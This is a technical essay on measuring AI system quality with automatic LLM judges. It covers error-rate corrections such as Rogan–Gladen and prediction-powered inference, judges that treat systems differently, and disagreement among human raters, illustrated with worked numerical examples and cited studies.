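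Two numbers describe the judge's errors. *Sensitivity*, ρ (rho), is the probability that the judge accepts an adequate output. *Specificity*, η (eta), is the probability that it rejects an inadequate one. In the pool example, wrongly rejecting (b) lowers a judge's sensitivity, and wrongly accepting (d) lowers its specificity. The evaluator needs both numbers. If 90% of a system's summaries are adequate, a judge that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, but its specificity is 0 and its verdicts don't distinguish adequate summaries from inadequate ones.

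### Working back from the acceptance rate

Suppose a summariser has an α of 0.65, and the judge has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.7. Out of 1,000 summaries, 650 are adequate, and the judge accepts 455 of them. It also accepts 105 of the 350 inadequate ones by mistake. In total it accepts 560, or 56%. In general,

observed acceptance rate = αρ + (1 − α)(1 − η)

The raw rate is 9 points too low here, but it would be too high for a poor system. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which overrates every system whose true rate α is below 0.75 and underrates every system above that.

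Collecting the terms with α gives

observed = α(ρ + η − 1) + (1 − η)

and therefore

α = (observed + η − 1) / (ρ + η − 1)

For the summariser, this is (0.56 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.7 − 1) = 0.26 / 0.4 = 0.65, the true rate. The formula is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from a screening test that sometimes errs.

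Dividing by 0.4 returns the acceptance rate to the right scale, but it also multiplies any chance error in that rate by 1/0.4 = 2.5. With 1,000 automatic verdicts, the acceptance rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points, which becomes 3.9 points after the correction. About 150 human ratings would be just as precise.

The factor grows quickly as the judge gets worse. If ρ and η are both 0.52, it is 1/0.04 = 25, and a thousand verdicts from the judge are as informative as one or two human ratings. Such a judge accepts 48% of the outputs of a system that always fails and 52% of the outputs of a system that always succeeds, so the estimate of α depends on where the acceptance rate falls in a 4-point range. The summariser's expected acceptance rate is 50.6%, but a slightly lucky sample might give 53%, and the formula would then return an α of 125%.

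If ρ + η = 1, the judge accepts good and bad outputs at the same rate, and the formula divides by zero. If the sum is below 1, the evaluator can get a useful judge by reversing every verdict.

### Learning the error rates

To estimate ρ and η, the evaluator needs a *calibration set*, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge rate. The evaluator estimates ρ as the share of human-accepted outputs that the judge also accepts, and η as the share of human-rejected outputs that the judge also rejects. Von Däniken and colleagues represent the uncertainty in each with a Beta posterior, as they do for α.

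When a system is good, it is hard to estimate η, the share of inadequate outputs that the judge labels inadequate. If 99% of the system's outputs are adequate, 1,000 human-rated outputs will include about ten inadequate ones, which is far too few to measure η.

Lee and colleagues combine the sources of uncertainty in one formula. If the judge accepts a share p of n outputs, and the calibration set contains m₊ adequate and m₋ inadequate ones, the variance of the corrected estimate is approximately

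[ p(1 − p)/n + α²ρ(1 − ρ)/m₊ + (1 − α)²η(1 − η)/m₋ ] / (ρ + η − 1)²

Adding automatic verdicts shrinks only the first term. The other two depend on the human ratings, so more automatic verdicts cannot bring the total below their sum. In simulations with 1,000 automatic verdicts and 200 calibration ratings, 95% intervals based on this formula (with small adjustments) contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while intervals computed from the raw acceptance rate almost never contained it.

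The formula can also be used to decide how to divide the calibration ratings between adequate and inadequate outputs. If the judge accepts 80% of outputs and has the rates 0.9 and 0.7, a rule of thumb from Lee and colleagues allocates about 140 of 200 ratings to adequate outputs and 60 to inadequate ones. This is hard to apply in practice because the evaluator doesn't know which outputs are adequate until people have rated them.

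### Mixing human and automatic ratings

The calibration ratings are also direct evidence about α, and it would be wasteful to use them only for measuring the judge. Von Däniken and colleagues therefore proceed in two steps. They first compute the posterior for α from the human ratings alone. They then multiply it by the probability of the judge's acceptance count, m₊ᵃ, averaged over all plausible values of ρ and η:

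P(α | all ratings) ∝ P(α | human ratings) · ∫∫ P(m₊ᵃ | α, ρ, η) p(ρ) p(η) dρ dη

They solve this numerically because they know of no closed formula. The evaluator can repeat the second step with another metric, starting from the result so far.

The following table extends their simulation of the smallest significant gap, again in percentage points and for an α of 0.6. The last three columns add 10,000 automatic verdicts per system, from judges whose sensitivity and specificity both equal the stated value. The same human ratings are used to estimate both the share of each system's outputs that are adequate and the judge's error rates.

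| Human ratings per system | Human only | + judge at 0.7 | + judge at 0.9 | + judge at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.4 | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.6 |
| 500 | 6.1 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 2,500 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.3 |

A judge at 0.7 adds little to human ratings. With 2,500 human ratings alone, the smallest detectable gap is 2.7 points. Adding 10,000 automatic ratings at 0.7 lowers it only to 2.5 points if ρ and η have to be estimated from the same human ratings. Von Däniken and colleagues also report a detectable gap of 2 points for this combination, but that figure seems to assume that the evaluator already knows ρ and η exactly.

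### Two case studies

Von Däniken and colleagues tried the method on two existing datasets. The first came from the 2021 WMT competition and covered seven systems that translated news from English to German. Experts had marked the errors in 527 translations per system, and only error-free translations counted as adequate. The automatic verdicts, 1,000 per system, came from BLEURT, a metric trained on human ratings, and from SacreBLEU, a standard version of BLEU. Both metrics return graded scores, so the researchers set a threshold for each that made sensitivity and specificity as close to equal as possible. Both rates were about 0.6 for BLEURT and about 0.52 for SacreBLEU.

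The second dataset, Spot The Bot, consists of conversations between chatbots. People read them and labelled each speaker human or bot, and a chatbot's output counted as adequate only if everyone labelled it human. There were about 600 human ratings per chatbot, plus 10,000 automatic verdicts, again made by applying a threshold, this time to scores from a dialogue metric called USR.

The next table shows the probability that the first system in each pair is better. As before, a difference is significant only if this probability is more than 0.975. The last column adds BLEURT's verdicts for the translation systems and USR's for the chatbots.

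| Pair, with α from all human ratings | All human ratings | 100 human ratings | 100 human + automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| FacebookAI (0.67), VolcTrans (0.64) | 0.798 | 0.615 | 0.742 |
| FacebookAI (0.67), HuaweiTSC (0.58) | 0.998 | 0.904 | 0.933 |
| VolcTrans (0.64), HuaweiTSC (0.58) | 0.978 | 0.843 | 0.801 |
| Blenderbot (0.38), Lost in Conversation (0.30) | 0.999 | 0.882 | 0.889 |
| Blenderbot (0.38), KVMemNN (0.24) | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.989 |
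| Lost in Conversation (0.30), KVMemNN (0.24) | 0.989 | 0.827 | 0.851 |

With all the human ratings, five of the six differences are significant. With 100 ratings per system, only one is, and adding the automatic verdicts doesn't make any of the others significant. For one pair, adding BLEURT made the evaluators less sure of the right answer. SacreBLEU changed each of the three translation figures by less than 0.02.

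The test also favored the metrics, because the researchers estimated ρ and η from the full set of 527 or about 600 human ratings even when they simulated having only 100 for estimating α. An evaluator with only 100 ratings would know much less about the metric's errors.

The variance formula explains the poor result. With error rates estimated from 527 ratings, even a billion BLEURT verdicts would leave a standard error of about 11 points on a translation system's α, whereas 100 human ratings alone have a standard error of 5 points. For SacreBLEU, the standard error would be over 50 points, too large for the estimate to be useful. Von Däniken concluded in the later thesis that the metrics of the time were too weak to replace human ratings and that the available test sets were too small for the metrics to add much.

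BLEURT and USR are old metrics, and a current language model would presumably do better on both tasks. The strict definitions of "adequate" also affect α. If every rater has to approve, adding a rater can lower α but never raise it, so Blenderbot's α of 0.38 partly reflects how many people rated each conversation.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen formula can be worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues compared it with averaging the same number of human ratings, assuming unlimited automatic verdicts. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least about 0.85 for the correction to do better on any system. At 0.9, it does better only if α is between 0.17 and 0.83, which excludes most systems anyone would want to use. Seven current judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, all fell short on votes from Chatbot Arena. On AlpacaEval, an easier test, the smaller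 GPT-4.1-mini passed.

*Prediction-powered inference*, a method from 2023, avoids this problem by starting from the human ratings and using the judge only to adjust them. Let h be the share of calibration outputs that people accept, c the share of the same outputs that the judge accepts, and p the judge's acceptance rate on a large set that nobody has rated by hand. The estimate is

α = h + λ(p − c)

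The original method sets λ to 1. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ that gives the smallest variance. The other methods are special cases. With λ = 0, the evaluator ignores the judge, and with λ = 1/(ρ + η − 1), the result is exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimate.

Say people accept 65 of 100 calibration summaries. The judge accepts 60 of them but only 56% of 10,000 others, which suggests that the calibration summaries were slightly better than average. The original method subtracts the full 4-point difference and returns 61%. If the judge correctly classifies about 70% of both adequate and inadequate summaries, Rogan–Gladen subtracts 10 points and returns 55%. With those rates, the best λ is only about 0.36, and subtracting that fraction of the difference gives roughly 64%. A weak judge's acceptance rate fluctuates mostly by chance, so the adjustment should be small, and for a useless judge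 the best λ is 0.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that with large samples and an imperfect judge, even the original method has a smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen. For yes/no verdicts, PPI++ with the best λ reaches the smallest possible variance, as does maximum likelihood, which picks the values of α, ρ and η that make all the ratings most probable. The mixed estimate of 2022 uses the same probabilities, so it should do about as well.

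In their simulations, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges and a tenth of the votes for calibration. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide with Rogan–Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with the original prediction-powered method, and 0.27 to 0.30 with PPI++. Intervals based on the judges' uncorrected verdicts were unreliable and in some cases never contained the true win rate.

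Each calibration set had only 41 to 49 human votes, and by the usual formula those votes alone would give intervals about 0.23 to 0.26 wide. There is no sign that the judges saved any human effort. Part of the reason may be that people choose between two strong chatbots largely by taste, which no judge can predict well.

Rogan–Gladen has one advantage over prediction-powered inference. It does not need the calibration outputs to be typical of the outputs under test, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same on both. Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 is calibrated on a poor summariser with an α of 0.5. The judge accepts 60% of the summaries, so prediction-powered inference in its original form subtracts 10 points from later acceptance rates. On a good summariser with an α of 0.9, the judge accepts 84%, which this method corrects to 74%.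 Rogan–Gladen gives the correct figure, (0.84 − 0.3)/0.6 = 90%. Lee and colleagues confirmed this pattern in simulations.

### Judges that treat systems differently

That assumption often fails. In 2022, von Däniken and colleagues noticed that BLEURT's error rates differed between translation systems, so they estimated the rates separately for each system.

In a later paper, *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics*, von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak (2024) studied the problem with graded scores. They used Chinese-to-English translations by 15 systems from the 2023 WMT competition and the metric XCOMET, which correlated best with human scores that year. They fitted one curve to convert XCOMET scores into human scores for all systems together, and another for each system. On the human scale, 0 is a perfect translation and errors make the score negative. An XCOMET score of 0.7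 corresponded to an average human score of −5.2 for the best system, Lan-BridgeMT, but to −10.2 for the worst, NLLB-Greedy.

To see how much this matters, the paper applied the common curve to every system and compared the result with the system's human average. XCOMET underrated Lan-BridgeMT by 0.82 points and overrated NLLB-Greedy by 2.00. These errors differ by 2.82 points, more than 60% of the gap between the best and worst systems' human scores. NLLB-Greedy rose from 15th place to 12th, and Lan-BridgeMT fell to second, behind GPT-4. The paper covers only one competition, but a check on random splits of a single system's ratings confirmed that the deviations were too systematic to be chance.

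Differences of this kind can mislead anyone who calibrates a judge once and reuses the result. For example, two summarisers, A and B, might both produce adequate summaries 80% of the time. The judge's sensitivity is 0.9 for both, but its specificity is 0.7 for A and only 0.5 for B, perhaps because B's mistakes are better disguised. The judge therefore accepts 78% of A's summaries and 82% of B's. An evaluator who corrects both figures using A's error rates gets 80% for A and nearly 87% for B, which widens the spurious gap from 4 points to almost 7.

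*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a worse case with real data. It compared two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, where the right answers are known. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points better, but the raw verdicts from the judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Rogan–Gladen with shared calibration increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points, which excluded the true difference. Calibrating separately for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but at −64 to +53 points it was too wide to show which model was better. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 14.9 points.

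Fiedler proposes two warning signs: a low value of J = ρ + η − 1, the number that the Rogan–Gladen formula divides by, and a difference in J between the systems. Both were present in biology, where Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. But shared calibration can mislead even without these signs. In mathematics, J was 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could have been chance. The two models were practically tied, yet shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. PPI++ estimated the gap at 0.9 points, with an interval that included the true value.

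Some researchers try to model the causes of a judge's errors instead. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for different error rates in different groups of outputs. This should help when the groups explain why the judge treats systems differently, though each extra group needs its own human ratings. Another approach is to remove a known bias, such as a preference for long answers. But *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that correcting for length made it harder to find the best summaries on SummEval, a collection of machine summaries with human scores. Length correlated with the human scores there at 0.79, so the judge's bias towards longer summaries was largely justified. The correction helped only on a test where length was unrelated to quality. An evaluator needs human ratings to tell which situation applies.

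### How many human ratings a judge can save

Calibrating each system separately is the safest course, and it means collecting new human ratings for every system. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, worked out how far an automatic judge can reduce that number. They considered every method that gives an unbiased estimate from a few human verdicts and any number of automatic ones. The best possible saving depends only on r, the correlation between the two kinds of verdict:

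saving factor = 1 / (1 − r²)

A factor of 2 means that 100 human ratings are as good as 200 would be without the judge. In terms of the judge's error rates, r² = α(1 − α)(ρ + η − 1)² / (p(1 − p)), where p is the judge's acceptance rate. For a system with an α of 0.65, unlimited verdicts from a judge with ρ = η = 0.9 make 100 human ratings as good as about 262. The equivalent is 117 ratings if both rates are 0.7, and only 104 if they are 0.6, as for BLEURT.

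Dorner and colleagues' main result is that the saving factor can't exceed 2 if the judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates. For example, suppose 90% of a summariser's outputs are adequate, and the judge is right about 90% of them. The saving is greatest if all the judge's errors are rejections of adequate summaries. Even then, the judge rejects 20% of the summaries and only half of those are really inadequate, so the saving factor is 1.8.

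In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, savings above a factor of 2 were rare and occurred only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. Better judges don't remove the limit, because the systems people most want to evaluate are usually the newest and improve at the same pace. A judge could exceed the limit on tasks where checking an output is much easier than producing it. That may be true of finding factual errors in a summary, since the judge can consult the source, but it is less clearly true of deciding whether the summary chose the right facts.

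An uncorrected judge that is weaker than the systems it grades can rank them in reverse order. For example, if the judge's own answers serve as the key to a multiple-choice exam, a system may get right every question that the judge does, plus some more. Each extra right answer differs from the key and counts as a mistake, so when all the systems are like this, the best one gets the lowest mark. Dorner and colleagues produced this reversal with GPT-4's answers as the key, although GPT-4 was right on 84% of the questions.

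For the same reason, a high rate of agreement with people is not enough. If a judge agrees with people on 85% of outputs, its errors on the other 15% could all be in a system's favour or all against it. In the worst case, the judge's raw rates can put two systems in the wrong order even if their true rates are almost 30 points apart. The judge would have to agree with people on more than 99% of each system's outputs to guarantee the right order for two systems that differ by 2 points. Real errors partly cancel out, but the agreement rate alone isn't enough to work out by how much.

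### Errors in the human verdicts

All of these corrections treat the human verdicts as correct. Lee and colleagues, for instance, assume that raters either agree or have an agreed way of settling disagreements. If the human verdicts are wrong, the error carries over into the corrected estimate.

Suppose a newspaper's summariser has a true α of 0.90, and the raters wrongly reject 5% of adequate summaries and wrongly accept 10% of inadequate ones. They will accept 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 86.5% of the summaries. With enough ratings, every method described above will converge on 86.5%, and more ratings will only narrow the interval around that wrong number. The evaluator could apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the raters, but would first need to measure their sensitivity and specificity, which requires verdicts more reliable than theirs.

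Correction can make the estimate worse if the judge is more accurate than the raters. A judge that always gave the correct verdict would disagree with the raters on 5.5% of the summaries, and each disagreement would count as the judge's error in the calibration set. A third of the 13.5% of summaries that the raters reject are actually adequate, so the judge would appear to have a specificity of only 67%. The correction would then replace the judge's correct estimate that 90% of the summaries are adequate with the raters' 86.5%.

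## When competent raters give different verdicts

Three careful people may well disagree about whether (c), "Residents get free entry to Park Road until 2028", is an adequate summary of the council news. The oracle's definition implies that at least one of them is wrong, but whether that is fair depends on why they disagree.

### Slips, ambiguity and principled differences

The rater who accepts (d) after misreading "keep" as "close" has made a slip, which a second look would correct.

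Ambiguous instructions cause a different kind of disagreement. Suppose the evaluator tells raters to reject any summary that "adds information". One rater rejects (a) because the news item doesn't give the cost as the reason for the closure. Another accepts it because every fact in it comes from the news item. Both have followed the instruction, and they would probably agree if the evaluator explained what counts as adding information.

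Raters can also disagree on principle, even when they understand the instruction the same way. One may accept (e), the word-for-word copy, because it omits nothing, while another rejects it because it saves no time. The evaluator can tell all raters to reject copies, but this replaces their judgement with the evaluator's and doesn't show that any of them was mistaken.

Disagreement between raters is noise around a true answer only when it comes from slips. If slips are independent and not too frequent, they cancel out as the number of raters grows. When the disagreement comes from ambiguity or a principled difference, extra raters show more precisely how opinion divides, but they don't show that the minority is wrong.

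Researchers draw these boundaries in different places. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts both unclear guidelines and inattention as noise, and uses "signal" only for disagreements that come from people's beliefs and experiences. That makes sense for an evaluator who can still rewrite the guidelines, but once the ratings have been collected, neither reading of "adds information" is an error. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey, sorts disagreements by whether they come from the text, the task or the rater, and notes that these sources interact. For example, an ambiguous sentence may divide raters according to their backgrounds.

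*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why raters disagree about chatbot replies, using two existing datasets in which several people judged pairs of replies to the same request. Raters disagreed about which reply was better in 39% of the 10,000 pairs in MultiPref and 24% of the 12,000 in HelpSteer2, even after the researchers set aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Agreement was low, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

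Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs. The most common cause of disagreement they found was a difference in length, in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. In one pair, the replies to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32% of the disagreements, and an unclear request to 20% and 22%. Mistakes in a reply, which one rater might miss or consider minor, contributed to 14% and 24%. A disagreement could have several causes.

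They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences and not rater error. This is plausible, but their method can't quite establish it. Most pairs of replies differ in length or layout, so a reader who looks for a sensible reason for a disagreement will usually find one, even if a rater clicked the wrong button. Asking the same raters to judge the same pairs again would be a better test.

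### Combining the verdicts

Evaluators usually reduce several verdicts on an output to one. If three raters each accept an output with probability 0.8, independently of one another, the chance that it passes depends on the rule:

majority: 0.8³ + 3 · 0.8² · 0.2 = 0.896

unanimity: 0.8³ = 0.512

So the same opinions give a pass rate of 90% or 51%, depending on the rule for combining them. The rule can also decide which of two systems wins. Suppose a random 80% of raters accept each output of system A, while all raters accept the same 70% of system B's outputs and reject the rest. System B then passes 70% of the time under either rule, so it loses to A when A passes 90% and beats A when A passes 51%.

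| An output passes if | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| at least one of three raters accepts it | 99% | 70% |
| a majority of three accept it | 90% | 70% |
| one rater, picked at random, accepts it | 80% | 70% |
| all three accept it | 51% | 70% |

A leads by 20 points under majority vote and trails by 19 under unanimity. The number of raters matters too. With nine raters, A's pass rate is 98% by majority and 13% by unanimity. An adequacy rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the voting rule and the number of raters. The statistical corrections for automatic judges will converge on whichever figure the rule produces.

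Majority vote corrects slips well. If each rater errs independently 10% of the time, a majority of three errs only 2.8% of the time. It works less well when raters disagree on principle. Suppose 60% of readers would reject (c). A random panel of three will then reject it 65% of the time, so the verdict depends partly on who is on the panel. A panel of a thousand would almost certainly reject (c), but 40% of readers would still accept it.

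### When more than one answer is valid

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to score systems without assuming that each item has one right answer. In its example, a human or machine rater must say whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory towards a person or group. An American may answer "No", taking "Cheesehead" as an affectionate name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers, a football team, while a Dutch rater may answer "Yes", knowing the word as a slur from the Second World War.

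The Cheesehead item is ambiguous because its instructions don't identify the intended reading. Guerdan and colleagues distinguish this from vagueness, where the instructions don't make clear where to draw the line. Either can make an item *indeterminate*, meaning it has more than one correct response. An item's *valid response set* contains every response that is correct under at least one reasonable interpretation. For the Cheesehead item, this set is {Yes, No}.

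The usual practice is to combine the human ratings into a single *gold label* and count how often the system matches it. Guerdan and colleagues instead count a response as correct if it belongs to the valid response set:

gold-label score = P(response = gold label)

true performance = P(response ∈ valid response set)

If the gold label is valid, every response that matches it counts as correct under both definitions. Some responses that don't match it are also valid, so the gold-label score can't exceed the true performance. In a simulation, the gap between them grew with the share of indeterminate items.

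A test might have 1,000 items, of which 200 are indeterminate. A system that matches the gold label on 720 of the 800 determinate items and 100 of the indeterminate ones scores 82%. Its true performance depends on how many of its 180 mismatches are valid, but finding every valid response to every item would take a lot of work. Guerdan and colleagues therefore suggest two ways to bound true performance when the valid responses are only partly known.

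The *prevalence bound* requires only an estimate of how many items are indeterminate, which people can make by examining a random sample. In the example, the evaluator knows that 20% are indeterminate but not which ones. All 180 mismatches could be valid responses to indeterminate items, so the true performance is between 82% and 100%. The *partition bound* requires the evaluator to identify the indeterminate items. The 80 mismatches on determinate items are certainly wrong, so the range narrows to 82% to 92%. If the questions are all yes/no and both answers are valid for every indeterminate item, the true performance is exactly 92%.

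To find the indeterminate items, Guerdan and colleagues suggest ranking all items by rater agreement and picking a cut-off. This shortcut can misclassify both kinds of item. Raters' mistakes lower agreement on items with a clear answer, and raters may agree unanimously on an indeterminate item, as three Americans might about "Cheesehead". The score also has to be read with care, because a system that tosses a coin gets full marks on every yes/no item for which both answers are valid.

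Guerdan and colleagues state that their framework covers only forced-choice tasks, not open-ended ones such as summarisation. A summariser has no short list of responses to choose from, and its valid response set would be the whole acceptable set. But anyone judging the summary must choose between "adequate" and "inadequate", and both answers may be valid for (a). The framework can therefore describe verdicts on summaries.

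### Ticking every reasonable answer

The verdicts are the subject of the group's next paper. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, examine what an evaluator loses by using forced choice instead of letting raters tick every reasonable option, their *response set*. They break the distribution of forced-choice ratings for an item into three parts:

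O = F · E · θ*

Here θ* is the distribution of response sets that raters would consistently give if they took care. For a yes/no question, it is the shares of raters who find only "Yes" reasonable, only "No", or both. The matrix E gives the probability that a slip turns one response set into another. The matrix F gives the probability that a rater with a given response set picks each option when only one is allowed. O is the resulting distribution of picks, the only one of these that the evaluator sees.

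Suppose 100 people judge whether (a) is adequate and nobody makes a mistake. Thirty find only "Yes" reasonable, thirty find only "No" reasonable, and forty find both reasonable. If those forty all answer "No" when forced to choose, the result is 30 "Yes" and 70 "No". A second group, in which thirty find only "Yes" reasonable and seventy find only "No" reasonable, would produce the same result. Yet 70% of the first group find "Yes" reasonable, compared with 30% of the second.

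Guerdan and colleagues prove that this information can't be recovered from the forced choices alone, even if raters make no mistakes, unless the list has an option for each possible response set. Adding "Maybe" to "Yes" and "No" is enough, provided raters always choose it when they find both answers reasonable.

The loss matters when an evaluator chooses an automatic judge by how often it agrees with people. A judge that shares the first group's opinions exactly but answers "Yes" when in doubt would accept (a) 70% of the time, while the group accepts it 30% of the time. A judge with the second group's opinions would match the first group's figures and look better, although it considers (a) unacceptable far more often than the first group does.

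The paper studies the problem by having five language models judge comments from Civil Comments, a collection of online comments that people have rated for toxicity. The published ratings don't separate "not toxic" from "hard to say", so the researchers introduced β, the probability that someone who gave one of these answers would also have found "toxic" reasonable. They counted a comment as toxic if at least half of the raters would have included "toxic" in their response sets, and measured how often each judge led to the same decision.

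With β at 0, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was the best judge, making the same decision as people on 61% of comments. With β at 0.3, it fell to 55% and Mistral Small rose to 84%. The usual validation method, which counts matches with the majority label, still selected Sonnet 3.5, although its consistency with people's decisions was 34% lower than the best judge's in relative terms.

This result depends on an assumed β, because nobody had asked the original raters for response sets. The researchers argue that 0.3 is plausible because the two models closest to the human ratings had values of 0.32 and 0.44, while the other three were between 0.04 and 0.11. The estimated amount of toxicity is just as sensitive to β, since raising it from 0 to 0.05 doubled the share of comments that counted as toxic.

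The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, extends the experiments to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. The largest loss it reports is 31%, which replaces the earlier 34%. In an example from its software documentation, forced-choice validation ranked the best judge, o3-mini, fourth. The documentation recommends collecting both kinds of rating for about 100 items, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of the response sets behind an existing forced-choice dataset. Ticking boxes may be less work than choosing one option when the only options are "Yes" and "No", though it could take longer with many options.

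In simulations for the first version, the way people and models resolved their doubts did more harm to the choice of judge than slips did. Even when raters slipped 30% of the time, the ranking of judges usually held, because the same human mistakes affected every judge's score. But slips substantially distorted estimates of how common a property is, such as an adequacy rate. Decisions based on one rating per item also differed from those of the whole population of raters on about 30% of items.

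### How well raters agree in practice

Studies from 2025 and 2026 often report *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is unrelated to the adequacy rate α. It resembles Cohen's kappa, but it works for any number of raters and can count near misses on a scale as partial agreement.

The same raters can agree more on one question than on another. In *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026), three raters scored a chatbot's answers to students' questions about university policy. They were unanimous on whether an answer was grounded in the source documents for 90% of the answers (Krippendorff's alpha 0.89), but on whether it was correct for only 56% (alpha 0.69). In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies. Their kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user, 0.69 for reframing and 0.40 for endorsement, though with so few replies the kappa for endorsement could be anywhere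 from 0.04 to 0.64.

General carelessness can't easily explain such differences, because it would affect every question, though some questions may invite more slips than others. Either way, calling a rater reliable means little without saying on which question.

Raters also disagree about text written by people. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), raters of students' answers disagreed on several criteria, but their total scores were fairly stable, so agreement on an overall mark can hide disagreement about the reasons for it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts, for example for negative campaigning. Krippendorff's alpha was below 0.4 in half of them. Specialists don't necessarily agree more. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026),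 experts answering multiple-choice questions about 24 research papers in their own field reached only 0.34.

Low agreement between human raters also affects how an automatic judge's agreement with them should be interpreted. In *Observational Equivalence*, most models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, on easy and hard tasks alike. A kappa of 0.4 between judge and rater may therefore be as good as the task permits, but that doesn't make the judge's verdicts correct. Comparing a judge with the average of several raters can also make it look better than it is, because averaging removes some of the raters' individual quirks. *What Users Cannot See* warns that, for this reason, a model may agree with the average of two experts better than the experts agree with each other, without being a better judge than either.

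Automatic judges also disagree with one another. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) gave three models identical prompts for evaluating the same answers, and agreement between the models averaged a kappa of 0.12. On two of the three criteria, Llama accepted nearly everything, while Olmo and Qwen were stricter. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, found that a single model may give the same text different scores when it rates it again. Zhang and colleagues report that automatic judges consistently pick a winner even when people are divided, which penalises a chatbot for asking what an unclear request means.

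### Untrained raters

Low agreement can also mean that the raters can't do the task. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, Clark, August and colleagues (2021) recruited 780 people online, showed each of them five stories, news articles or recipes, and asked whether a person or a machine had written each one. This question has a correct answer, so wrong answers can't be explained as principled differences between raters. People were right 58% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 50% of the time when it was GPT-3, which is no better than guessing. For GPT-3, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was between 0.00 and 0.05.

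The raters often gave contradictory reasons. Some took spelling mistakes as evidence of a human author and others as evidence of a machine. Combining their verdicts wouldn't have helped, since a majority vote among people who are guessing is no more accurate than a single guess.

Clark and colleagues tried three kinds of brief training with 1,170 new people. The best, three practice rounds with explanations, raised accuracy at spotting GPT-3's text to 55%. It also led people to consider more useful evidence, doubling the share of comments about content from 25% to 50%. Agreement between raters stayed low, with Krippendorff's alpha never above 0.11. GPT-3 is now very old, and there is little reason to think that untrained people find newer models' text easier to spot.

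### The case for a single label

Many evaluators still keep a single label per item when raters disagree. They argue that the label has to support a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an editor prints a summary, and that much of the disagreement disappears when competent raters receive proper instructions.

The best evidence for that argument comes from *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021). The paper distinguishes *descriptive* annotation, which surveys people's own beliefs, from *prescriptive* annotation, which asks everyone to apply one belief set out in guidelines. Sixty people, in three groups of 20, judged whether the same 200 Twitter posts were hateful. The descriptive group answered according to personal feeling, the second group received detailed guidelines, and the third received only a short definition of hate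 speech.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two raters. The short definition reduced disagreement no more than having no definition, but the detailed guidelines removed most of it. When raters who have detailed guidelines still disagree, either someone misapplied the guidelines or the guidelines need work. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes that raters record which guideline they relied on for each label, which should make it easier to tell which problem occurred.

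The experiment covers one set of guidelines and one topic, and it measures consistency, not correctness. As Guerdan and colleagues pointed out in 2024, raters could label a comment derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. Every item would then have a definite answer, but the results would be misleading if the list was poor. A newspaper could get near-perfect agreement by telling raters to accept any summary that mentions the vote, but they would then accept summary (d), which is false, every time.

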